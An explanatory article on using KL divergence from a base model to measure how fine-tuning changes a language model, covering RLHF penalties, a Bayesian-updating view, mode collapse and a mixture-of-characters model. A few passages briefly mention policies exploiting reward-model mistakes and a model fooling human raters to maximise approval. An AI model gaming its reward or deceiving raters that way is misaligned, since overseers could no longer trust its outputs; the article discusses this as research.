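# KL divergence from the base model as a measure of how far fine-tuning moves a language model's character

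## Base models, characters and KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A language model is a probability distribution over text, so researchers can use KL divergence to compare a model before and after further training, and they often quote the result as the distance the model has moved. It is less clear whether that number also describes a change of character. A character here is a stable pattern of traits, goals and manner of speaking that a model can write as. A model can write as a great many characters before the further training, but afterwards it mostly writes as the helpful assistant that users of ChatGPT or Claude meet.

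### Predicting text, and the people in it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce writing, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge body of books, news articles, code and forum conversations. This stage is called pretraining, and a model that has had only pretraining is a base model.

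A base model continues documents, so it answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model outputs George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and plant breeders' rights. The output reads like fragments of a web page about 2006. Tülu 3 405B, which has had this further training, responds to the same words with two sentences stating that Bush was the president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009.

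Much pretraining text involves people, and predicting what they write or do next requires some model of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the authors' employer, Anthropic. Linda wants a reference from her ex-colleague David, who has been after the same job for months and gives her a lukewarm one. To write that story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and which of them knows what the other wants. The same goes for a forum argument or a speech by Barack Obama. Marks and colleagues, like many sources, call a figure that a model has learned to simulate in this way a "persona"; "character" means the same thing.

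The model is not committed to one character in advance. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares it to a performer in improvised theatre. At any point, the model holds a distribution over all the characters consistent with the text so far, and that distribution narrows as a dialogue goes on. For example, a letter that opens "I write with great regret" could come from a landlord, a resigning minister or a disappointed customer, but its second paragraph will rule out most of the possible writers.

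A base model can therefore play an assistant without any further training or change to its parameters. Marks and colleagues describe the traditional trick of formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, sometimes after examples. Askell and colleagues began the input with fourteen conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully. After such an opening, the most likely continuation is another helpful reply.

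### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning does alter the parameters. It is further training of a pretrained model on narrower material, and the classic recipe for turning a base model into an assistant is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, set out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge text, and the training went in three steps:

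1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI trained the base model GPT-3 to predict those responses. This is supervised fine-tuning. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned to turn a response into a score that matched their preferences.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote its own responses to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring responses likelier.

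The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but on text made up of questions and answers. Lambert says it mainly teaches the model to respond reliably in that format. Reinforcement learning acts on whole responses, and it can push the model away from bad ones as well as towards good ones. Lambert credits it with the warmth and polish that people now expect. A newer variant replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

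According to Marks and colleagues, the model continues to simulate characters throughout fine-tuning, which selects and refines one of them. They are unsure how complete that account is. If it is roughly right, fine-tuning starts from a distribution in which the assistant is one of very many characters and ends with a distribution in which the assistant is nearly always the one speaking. KL divergence is the obvious candidate for a single measure of how far the resulting character is from where the model began, since training pipelines already compute it. But KL divergence compares the probabilities of texts, and a character also has dispositions, which include what it would do in situations that never came up in training.

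### The definition, with two outcomes

For two distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of each outcome's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when the base is 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

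Take a base model that, after some particular question, gives a certain polite reply 1% of the time. After fine-tuning it gives that reply 50% of the time. Lump every other reply together as a single second outcome, which falls from 99% to 50%. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}=0.5\,\ln\frac{0.50}{0.01}+0.5\,\ln\frac{0.50}{0.99}=1.956-0.342=1.61\ \text{nats},$$

or 2.33 bits. The first term belongs to the polite reply. It has become fifty times likelier, the logarithm of fifty is 3.91, and the fine-tuned model gives the reply half the time. The second term is small and negative because everything else has lost only about half its probability.

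Swap the two distributions and the answer changes. A model that starts at 50% and drops to 1% has moved by 0.64 nats, although the same two distributions are in play. Some other moves, with the trained model as P and the starting model as Q:

| Probability at the start | Probability after training | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.64 |
| 1% | 100% | 4.61 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.01 |
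| 0% | 1% | infinite |

Fine-tuning adds a lot to the KL divergence from the base model when it makes a rare reply common. Eliminating a reply that was already rare adds almost nothing, and the divergence becomes infinite if the fine-tuned model can produce a reply that the base model never could. KL divergence isn't a true distance, though people in the field do call it "KL distance", because its value depends on which model is measured against which.

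### Which direction training uses

Since the order matters, it is worth knowing which one a given piece of training has in its objective. Reinforcement learning on language models has often included a KL penalty, and the quantity to be maximised is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where π is the model in training, r is the reward, and π with the subscript "ref" is the reference model, the fixed point from which the penalty counts. The number β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify each nat. The model in training comes first in the divergence, so the samples are its own. As Lambert explains, the penalty is large when the new model puts substantial probability on text that the reference model finds unlikely.

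The KL penalty is useful because reward alone has a degenerate optimum, a model that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. With the penalty, the optimum keeps the spread of the original model but shifts it towards reward, which they interpret as Bayesian updating of a prior. Developers have also set the divergence directly. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture to accompany the textbook, Lambert recalls that the first RLHF work on language models picked a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β, raising it when the divergence was too high and lowering it when the divergence was below the target. Runs with different random seeds then finished with the same total divergence, or KL budget, which made them comparable.

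Supervised training minimises the divergence in the opposite order, KL(data‖model), where "data" is the distribution that the written demonstrations come from. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio gives the average log-probability of the demonstrations under their own distribution, minus their average log-probability under the model. The first term does not depend on the model, and the second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary training loss, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. Because the samples come from the data, the model has to leave some probability on everything the demonstrators did.

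Supervised fine-tuning starts from the base model, but its loss contains no term that refers to the base model or keeps the fine-tuned model close to it. How far fine-tuning has moved the model therefore has to be measured separately.

A paper's code may not use the direction of KL divergence given in its formula. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) examines how open-source projects implement the penalty. Many compute a sound estimate of the divergence and then differentiate that estimate, which generally does not give the gradient of the divergence. With the simplest estimator, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. With a popular lower-variance estimator, the result is the gradient of the divergence with the two models swapped. In the paper's small test problems, training with that estimator led to a different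 model from the one that optimizes the stated objective.

### From tokens to whole responses

Per-token KL compares the base and fine-tuned models' predictions of the next token and averages over the positions in a response. Sequence-level KL compares their distributions over whole responses. By the chain rule, it equals the expected sum of the next-token divergences across positions.

Write a response as tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ following a prompt $x$. Each model builds the probability of the whole response by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, each given everything before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the log-ratio between the two models also splits up token by token:

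$$\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{Q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Now average over responses drawn from P. The term for position t depends only on the text up to and including that token, so whatever comes later drops out. Hold the earlier text fixed and average over the token itself, and the result is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two next-token predictions at that point. Hence

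$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a full proof along these lines. Real responses vary in length, but *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) notes that the formula still holds if the stop signal is treated as a token in the vocabulary.

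A small KL divergence per token can add up to a large one over a whole response. If a trained model differs from its reference model by 0.1 nats per token, a round figure chosen for the arithmetic, it makes a typical token of its own about 10% more likely than the reference model does. Over a response of 500 tokens, the divergence adds up to 50 nats, or 72 bits. The trained model then makes a typical response of its own about 5 × 10²¹ times more likely than the reference model does.

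Sequence-level KL divergence therefore depends heavily on length. *VeriCache* (2026) states that if the average divergence at every step stays above some fixed value, the total grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. At 0.1 nats per token, a 50-token reply totals 5 nats and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning totals 1,000. Reinforcement learning can make responses much longer, so a rise in the sequence-level figure may partly reflect the added length. Dividing by length corrects for this but hides how the divergence is distributed. In a 500-token response, an average of 0.1 nats could mean a small difference at every position, or a difference of 5 nats at ten positions and none elsewhere.

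### Three choices behind every figure

Even with the direction and unit fixed, a reported divergence depends on the prompts, the model that generates the samples, and the reference model.

Both models' predictions depend on the prompt, so researchers report KL divergence as an average over a collection of prompts, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. The same fine-tuned model can therefore have a different average on a different mix of prompts. If it differs from its base by 40 nats on requests for code and by 2 nats on everything else, the average is 21 nats when half the prompts ask for code and 5.8 nats when a tenth do.

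The divergence is an average over text, so it depends on which model generated that text. In the chain rule, the preceding text comes from whichever model is first in the formula. A researcher may instead score both models on a fixed set of documents or on the other model's responses. This gives a valid average of per-token divergences, but not the sequence-level divergence in the stated direction. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) notes that a sequence-level objective determines where the text comes from, while a token-level objective leaves that choice open.

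KL divergence is defined here as a sum over infinitely many possible strings, so nobody computes it exactly for two neural language models. Researchers usually sample responses from the trained model, score them under both models and average the log-ratios. Amini and colleagues warn that this estimate is noisy and can be negative, although the true value never is. They use the chain rule to replace the log-ratio for each sampled token with the exact divergence between the two models' next-token predictions over the whole vocabulary. The new estimate has the same expected value and never a higher variance. It also varied the least of the estimates they compared on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews.

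For a reader interested in character, the most misleading part of a KL figure is the choice of reference model. In theory the reference is the pretrained model, as Korbak and colleagues define it, but in practice it is often a model that has already been fine-tuned. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* measures its KL penalty from a supervised model that had learned to answer as an assistant from about 13,000 prompts, so the figure leaves out the change from GPT-3 to that model. Lambert writes that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

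Measuring KL divergence from the supervised model leaves out the change made by supervised fine-tuning, which can be most of the total, and adding that step's divergence back afterwards does not give the divergence from the base model. In the polite reply example, suppose the base model gives the reply 1% of the time, the supervised model 50% and the final model 99%. The final model's divergence is 0.64 nats from the supervised model and 4.50 nats from the base model, seven times as much. The divergences for the two steps, 1.61 and 0.64 nats, add up to only 2.25, whereas an ordinary distance between two points is never greater than the sum of the distances through a third.

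Even when reinforcement learning starts from a base model, the KL penalty may not measure divergence from that base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek trained this way, with no supervised stage. The run lasted 10,400 steps, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. By the end, the penalty measured divergence from a version at most 400 steps old.

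Some recent training recipes have no KL penalty from which to read the divergence. Lambert lists several from 2026, including GLM-5, which removes the penalty to speed up improvement, and Kimi K3, which uses no reference model. On TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert's team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero. A training run can still log the divergence without penalising it, as one run on the base model OLMo-2-7B did. Otherwise, measuring the distance from the base model requires keeping a copy of that model, sampling responses from the finished assistant and scoring them under both models.

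## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule revises probabilities when evidence arrives. It multiplies the probability that each possibility had beforehand (the prior) by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true (the likelihood), then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is an update of this kind. The reference model is the prior over replies, the reward serves as the evidence, and β sets how strong the evidence is. On this view, a fine-tuned model is the earlier model with its possible replies reweighted, and the KL divergence between the two is the size of the update.

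*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the mathematics of fine-tuning with a KL penalty to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered.

### The best policy under the penalty

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model's policy is its distribution over replies to a prompt. Written out as sums, the penalised objective is

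$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Suppose π is the best policy there is. Adding a little probability to reply y changes J at the rate

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\beta.$$

This rate has to be the same for every reply. If it were higher for one reply than for another, moving some probability from the lower to the higher would raise J, and π would not be the best policy after all. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, reaches the same condition with a Lagrange multiplier, the textbook device for optimising under a constraint (here, that the probabilities add up to one). Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π gives

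$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy, π*, is the reference distribution with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. It is usually called the tilted distribution or the Gibbs distribution.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that nothing else does as well. Rearrange the formula to express the reward as β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and substitute that into J. The reference model drops out of the logarithms, leaving

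$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the maximum of J is β log Z, and only π* attains it.

### β as the strength of the evidence

Take a reply that the reference model gives 1% of the time. It earns a reward of 1, every other reply earns 0, and β is 0.2. Tilting multiplies the rewarded reply's probability by e⁵, about 148, and leaves the rest alone. The two weights are then 1.48 and 0.99, and the rewarded reply's share of the total is 1.48/2.47, or 60%. The update costs

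$$0.60\,\ln\frac{0.60}{0.01}+0.40\,\ln\frac{0.40}{0.99}\approx 2.1\ \text{nats}.$$

The average reward is 0.60 and the penalty is 0.2 × 2.1 = 0.42, so J is 0.181. A policy that gave the reply 50% or 70% of the time would score 0.177. One that gave it every time would score 0.079, because going from 60% to 100% adds more to the penalty than to the reward.

It may not be obvious what the "evidence" is here, since nobody has observed anything. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes nothing in π*, because the common factor cancels in Z. The rewarded reply now has reward 0 and the others −1, and the exponentials are 1 and 1/148, which one can read as probabilities. Imagine a judge who always approves the rewarded reply and approves any other reply one time in 148. The reference model writes something, and the judge approves it. By Bayes' rule the chance that it was the rewarded reply is 60%.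 A smaller β corresponds to a stricter judge:

| β | Factor on the rewarded reply's odds | Final probability | KL divergence from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | over 99.99% | 4.61 |

β does not determine the size of the update by itself, since the same evidence moves different priors by different amounts. Dymetman works out what it takes for 90% of a model's outputs to pass a check. If 10% of the reference model's outputs already pass, β must be about 0.23. If half of them pass, β can be just over 0.45, and if 90% pass, no reward is needed at all. Two runs with the same β on different base models are therefore hard to compare.

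The judge is hypothetical. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the likelihood comes from a model of how the world produces data, whereas here a developer sets the strength of the evidence by picking β, often by trial and error. Fan therefore describes the result as a generalised Bayes update with a pseudo-likelihood. The arithmetic is the same as in an ordinary update, but a large divergence may mean only that the developer chose a small β.

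### Training as variational inference

The formula gives the best of all possible distributions, but training can search only those that a particular neural network can represent. Nobody can compute Z either, which is a sum over every possible text. When statisticians cannot compute a posterior, one standard method is variational inference, in which they search a chosen family of manageable distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior.

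Dymetman's identity implies that raising J by any amount lowers KL(π‖π*) by that amount divided by β, because β log Z is a constant. The policy with the highest J in the family is therefore the one closest to π*. Korbak and colleagues add that the objective is an evidence lower bound. With the shifted rewards, log Z is the log-probability that the judge approves a reply from the reference model. J/β can never exceed log Z, and the gap between them is KL(π‖π*).

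The penalty uses KL(π‖π_ref), which measures how far the model has moved from the reference. A separate divergence, KL(π‖π*), measures how far the model still is from the target. In the 1% example, the model starts training 0 nats from the reference and 0.86 nats from the target, and a perfect run ends 2.09 nats from the reference and 0 nats from the target. Training pipelines log the distance from the reference, but computing the distance from the target would require Z, so a developer can't tell from the logs how close the model is to the posterior.

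Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of this view is that it separates choosing a target distribution, which they call modelling, from finding a way to sample from it, which they call inference. Training may reach a target that expresses the developers' wishes badly, or miss one that expresses them well. Fan shows that supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's own replies, each weighted by exp(reward/β), aims at the same π* as reinforcement learning, though it minimises the divergence in the opposite order, KL(π*‖π).

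### The limit of pure conditioning

Some requirements are all or nothing, such as that a chatbot must never curse or that a program must pass its tests. If acceptable replies get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, then as β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches the reference model conditioned on the reply being acceptable. In the limit, unacceptable replies have probability zero and acceptable ones keep their relative proportions. Dymetman calls this the filtered model, because anyone can produce it without training, by sampling from the reference model and discarding the unacceptable replies.

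Conditioning a model on an event produces a KL divergence from the base model equal to minus the logarithm of the event's prior probability. If one reply in 200 is acceptable, conditioning makes each acceptable reply 200 times more likely. The log-ratio is then ln 200 for every reply the new model gives, so the divergence is 5.3 nats (7.6 bits). Sampling from the base model until a reply is acceptable would take 200 attempts on average. For an event with a prior probability of one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

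Any other model that gives only acceptable replies has a higher KL divergence from the reference model than the filtered model does. Suppose the acceptable 0.5% consists of two replies, with prior probabilities of 0.4% and 0.1%. The filtered model gives them 80% and 20% of the time, and its divergence is 5.3 nats. A model that always gave the more common reply would have a divergence of 5.5 nats, and one that always gave the rarer reply would have a divergence of 6.9. The filtered model keeps the variety of the original, while the model that always gives the more common reply loses it, but their divergences differ by only 0.2 nats, so KL divergence from the reference model is a poor way to tell them apart.

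### Whether closeness to the original model is worth wanting

Korbak also made the argument in a forum post. The discussion there was about whether anyone should want the posterior, and no one disputed the algebra.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper with Jacob Hilton and others, agreed that modelling and inference are worth separating. But he thought that a model should often give its single best output every time, since the best action isn't random. Developers who want ten different samples can reward diversity. Staying close to web text seemed to him more of a hack than a principle, useful because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. A reward model is only accurate on text resembling its training data, and a policy that moves too fast can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

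Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, broadly disagreed, and thought it very important for RLHF to correspond to some real conditional of the original model. Christiano's position relies on people eventually being able to give good feedback on tasks as hard as telling the truth. Hubinger expected that they never will, in which case staying close to existing data protects against bad feedback. He added that if the goal is a model that predicts the world well, closeness to the data is part of that goal, and the KL penalty lets developers treat feedback as a way to extract one particular conditional distribution from the predictor.

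In a more practical comment, Hilton expected that any reasonable method of raising reward while limiting change would work, as long as training changes the policy only a little. With PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, developers could tune the settings and drop the KL penalty, because PPO already limits how far each update moves the policy. Korbak replied that such limits are implicit KL penalties, so one can still see the result as updating a prior.

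Hilton's prediction has held up in practice, since several 2026 training recipes have no KL penalty. This does little to settle the disagreement between Christiano and Hubinger. They disagree about what a model will do where the feedback is unreliable, and a high reward isn't evidence about that.

### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues turned Hubinger's view into a named hypothesis. They define the RLHF conditioning hypothesis as the claim that RLHF is well modelled as producing a predictive model that implements a particular conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than some sort of agent. If the hypothesis is true, a developer who understands the pretrained distribution and knows the condition can predict a good deal about the resulting model, including which characters it is likely to write as.

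Korbak's theorem is their best reason for hoping that fine-tuning works as Bayesian updating when developers use a KL penalty. Following the theorem, they interpret β, the strength of the penalty, as controlling the size of the update. A strong penalty produces a modest update, and no penalty produces an infinite one, in which the model treats the observation as absolute truth. They also see a reason to prefer modest updates, since many rewards make sense only up to a point. A model that maximises a human rater's confidence without limit may do so by finding outputs that fool the rater.

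The hypothesis is broader than the theorem because it concerns how trained models behave and generalise. It could be roughly true of a training run that meets none of the theorem's assumptions. Even when the theorem holds, the hypothesis could be useless if nobody can put the condition into words.

### Where the equivalence fails

With no penalty (β = 0), the reference model drops out of the objective and no longer serves as a prior. If several replies tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal. Dymetman stresses that a very small penalty is different because it selects the filtered model from among these mixtures. "Infinite update" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean the limit as β shrinks to zero, which is a definite posterior, or β = 0 itself, where incidental details of training determine the mixture. Actual runs stop well short of either. In the unpenalised OLMo-2-7B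 run that Lambert shows, the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated.

Developers can also stop training early, once the divergence reaches a threshold. Hubinger and colleagues do not believe that the formal result covers this method or PPO's limit on each step. Dymetman's geometry shows why we shouldn't expect it to cover early stopping. For any given average reward, exactly one distribution has the smallest divergence from the reference model, and it is a tilted one. It would be a coincidence if the optimiser had reached a tilted distribution when training stopped. Hubinger and colleagues still suspect that explicit and implicit limits have similar effects in practice, partly because Gao and colleagues found that an explicit penalty did not increase the true reward at a given divergence.

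*Unconverged training.* A model partway through a penalised run is not the optimum for its β either. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain Bai and colleagues' finding that average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence throughout RLHF training. The theorem describes the distribution training should end at, not how the model changes on the way there. Fan likewise limits the equivalence to the target distribution and does not claim that practical algorithms reach it.

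Each time a developer replaces the reference model with the latest checkpoint, the current posterior becomes the new prior, and the same reward counts again as new evidence. DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero went through 26 such rounds. If every round had reached its optimum, the tilts would have multiplied, and the final model would have been the base model tilted with β divided by 26. The rounds surely didn't converge, but the accumulated evidence in such a run can still become much stronger than the nominal β suggests.

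The exponential formula holds when the trained model comes first in the KL penalty, but not when the order is swapped, as it was in popular code that Tang and Munos examined. For the swapped penalty, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that the optimum is β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a number larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In the 1% example with β = 0.2, the rewarded reply ends at 80% instead of 60%. This optimum still reweights the reference model, but it isn't the posterior that Korbak and colleagues describe.

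Some rewards don't correspond to a clear condition. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that predicts what a camera will show. A reward of 1 whenever a cat is in the frame amounts to conditioning on a cat being there. If the reward is instead how beautiful people find the image, the model might condition on the world being more beautiful than its training data suggested, on the tastes of this particular rater, or on the image coming from someone who wants the rater's approval. The formula still defines a posterior, but all we can say for sure about the condition is that the image scored well with a reward model whose quirks are unknown.

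They suggest having a person estimate how likely an output is to have some property, and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. With β = 1, the exponential undoes the logarithm, and π* is exactly the reference model conditioned on the property, to the extent that the estimates are right. With β = 0.1, the estimate is raised to the tenth power, as though ten independent judges had all approved. A reply rated 0.9 is then upweighted relative to one rated 0.5 by a factor of about 360, compared with 1.8 when β = 1.

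### When the exact posterior is concentrated

Fine-tuned models tend to give much the same answer repeatedly, which is known as mode collapse. Korbak and colleagues present the KL penalty as the solution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues formally that if the reference model gives every action some probability, the penalised optimum does too, so the model cannot collapse onto one action or a few.

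The premise is true, but the conclusion is too strong, because a probability can be above zero and still be negligible. GX-Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, compare two replies under the exact optimum. Z cancels in the ratio, so

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

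If two replies were equally likely before fine-tuning and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the optimal policy makes the better reply more than 10⁴³ times likelier and will almost never produce the other. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that a KL penalty opposes this pressure but prevents collapse only with careful tuning.

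When the rewards are unequal, β determines which output is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good outputs. The first has reward 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the second has reward 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. They are equally likely at the optimum when β is about 0.13. A higher β favors the first output, while a lower β favors the second. At β = 0.1 the second is less than twice as likely as the first, but at β = 0.01 it is ten billion times as likely.

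When two replies have equal rewards, the second term vanishes, and they keep the ratio they had in the reference model for any β. A correct answer that was a thousand times rarer than another correct answer remains a thousand times rarer. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse too, because they want every good answer to be likely. They raise the reward of rare good answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum, and they report more diverse outputs from language models and chemistry models with no loss of quality. The result still fits the Bayesian formula, but it is an odd posterior because the added reward cancels the prior among the good answers.

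Hubinger and colleagues note that fine-tuned models often exhibit mode collapse, and take that as a sign that real RLHF departs from Korbak's limit and may depart from it in other, more worrying ways. (They don't mind the collapse itself, and suggest it could even make a model safer, since pretrained models give some probability to things no human would say.) If GX-Chen and colleagues are right, the inference is weak. A concentrated model may be what Bayes' rule gives when someone has set the evidence to be overwhelming, so a model with repetitive output could still be a posterior, but we can't assume that a posterior resembles its prior.

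### Collapse that the posterior does not explain

Binary rewards allow a sharper test, because the optimum keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers. Dymetman argues that training with a small β nonetheless tends towards a few correct answers. A network can learn to produce one correct answer by putting high probability on each of its tokens in turn. Matching the filtered model is harder, because the network has to spread its probability over all the correct answers in the right proportions, which means coordinating its predictions at every point where those answers diverge. Some networks provably cannot do this for some correctness checks. When a network cannot match the filtered model and β is small, even a slight gain in the share of correct answers outweighs any loss of variety.

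Dymetman demonstrates this on a model small enough to compute exactly. Its texts are three tokens long and use a vocabulary of three tokens (0, 1 and 2), so there are 27 possible texts. A text is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 are correct, and the base model produces one of these about 35% of the time. The trainable model's third token depends only on the second, so it cannot copy the first token directly, but it can produce a match by repeating one token throughout.

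At β = 0.2 the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the six other correct texts, to which the trained model gave almost no probability. The handicap doesn't fully explain this failure. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The collapsed model ended 0.67 from the filtered model by this measure, while another model with the same handicap came within 0.37. Dymetman also removed the handicap, so that the trained model could match the filtered model, but gradient ascent from the base model still led to collapse when β was small.

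Reversing the divergence, so that training minimises KL(filtered model‖π), rewards the policy for covering all the correct answers. In the toy model, the best policy by this measure was correct only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. Under this limitation, a developer could train for coverage or for correctness but not get both, and neither policy was close to the posterior.

Full-sized models don't always match the posterior. Dymetman cites several studies in which training with automatic checks on answers made models more likely to be right in a single attempt, but sometimes less likely than the base model to be right at least once in many attempts. This can't happen under the exact optimum for a binary reward at any positive β. Tilting raises the probability of a correct answer on every prompt where the reference model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, which also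 raises the chance of at least one success in any number of independent attempts. A model that does worse than its base on this measure has become less likely to solve some of the problems, so it is not the base model's posterior given that reward, whatever its KL divergence.

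## From a distribution over texts to a distribution over characters

Korbak's theorem is about texts. Tilting multiplies the probability of each reply by an amount that depends on its reward, and the algebra has no term for whoever might be writing. To say that fine-tuning makes one character likelier and another rarer takes a further assumption, that the base model is a mixture of characters:

$$\pi_0(x)=\sum_c w_c\,p_c(x),\qquad \sum_c w_c=1.$$

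Here π₀ is the base model, which is also the reference model. The probability that character c writes the text x is p_c(x), and w_c is the character's prior weight. Sampling from a mixture is like drawing a character at random, according to the weights, and having that character write the whole text.

The assumption is trivially true in one sense because, as Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, any language model's distribution is a mixture of some components, such as the sources of its training data. But the same distribution can be split in endless ways. Sorting texts by author gives components that add up to the original distribution, and so does sorting them by whether the first word has an even number of letters. The assumption is informative only if each component is a character with consistent traits, so that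 a component that is honest about a medical question is also honest about its own mistakes.

Wolf's team found that the internal representations of LLaMA models cluster by whether a text shows good or bad behaviour, which roughly fits the two-component mixture in their theory. But a cluster of rude sentences doesn't show that the model represents a rude character. *R$^2$A* (2026) uses a similar formula in which the weights depend on the task and the context, and notes that a network need not contain separate modules for selecting and playing a character.

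A character's prior weight depends on the context. Helpful assistants are rare in web text overall, but much more common after an opening formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. When developers fine-tune on dialogues, the relevant prior weight is the one given that kind of opening.

### How training changes the weights

Put the mixture into the formula for the tilted distribution:

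$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_c w_c\,p_c(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Write Z_c for the average of exp(reward/β) over the texts that character c writes:

$$Z_c=\sum_x p_c(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Multiplying and dividing each term by Z_c gives

$$\pi^*(x)=\sum_c \underbrace{\frac{w_c Z_c}{\sum_k w_k Z_k}}_{\text{new weight}}\;\underbrace{\frac{p_c(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z_c}}_{\text{tilted character}}.$$

The result is again a mixture of characters. Each character's new weight is its prior weight times the average of exp(reward/β) over its texts, renormalised so that the weights sum to one. Each character's own distribution over texts also tilts towards its high-reward texts.

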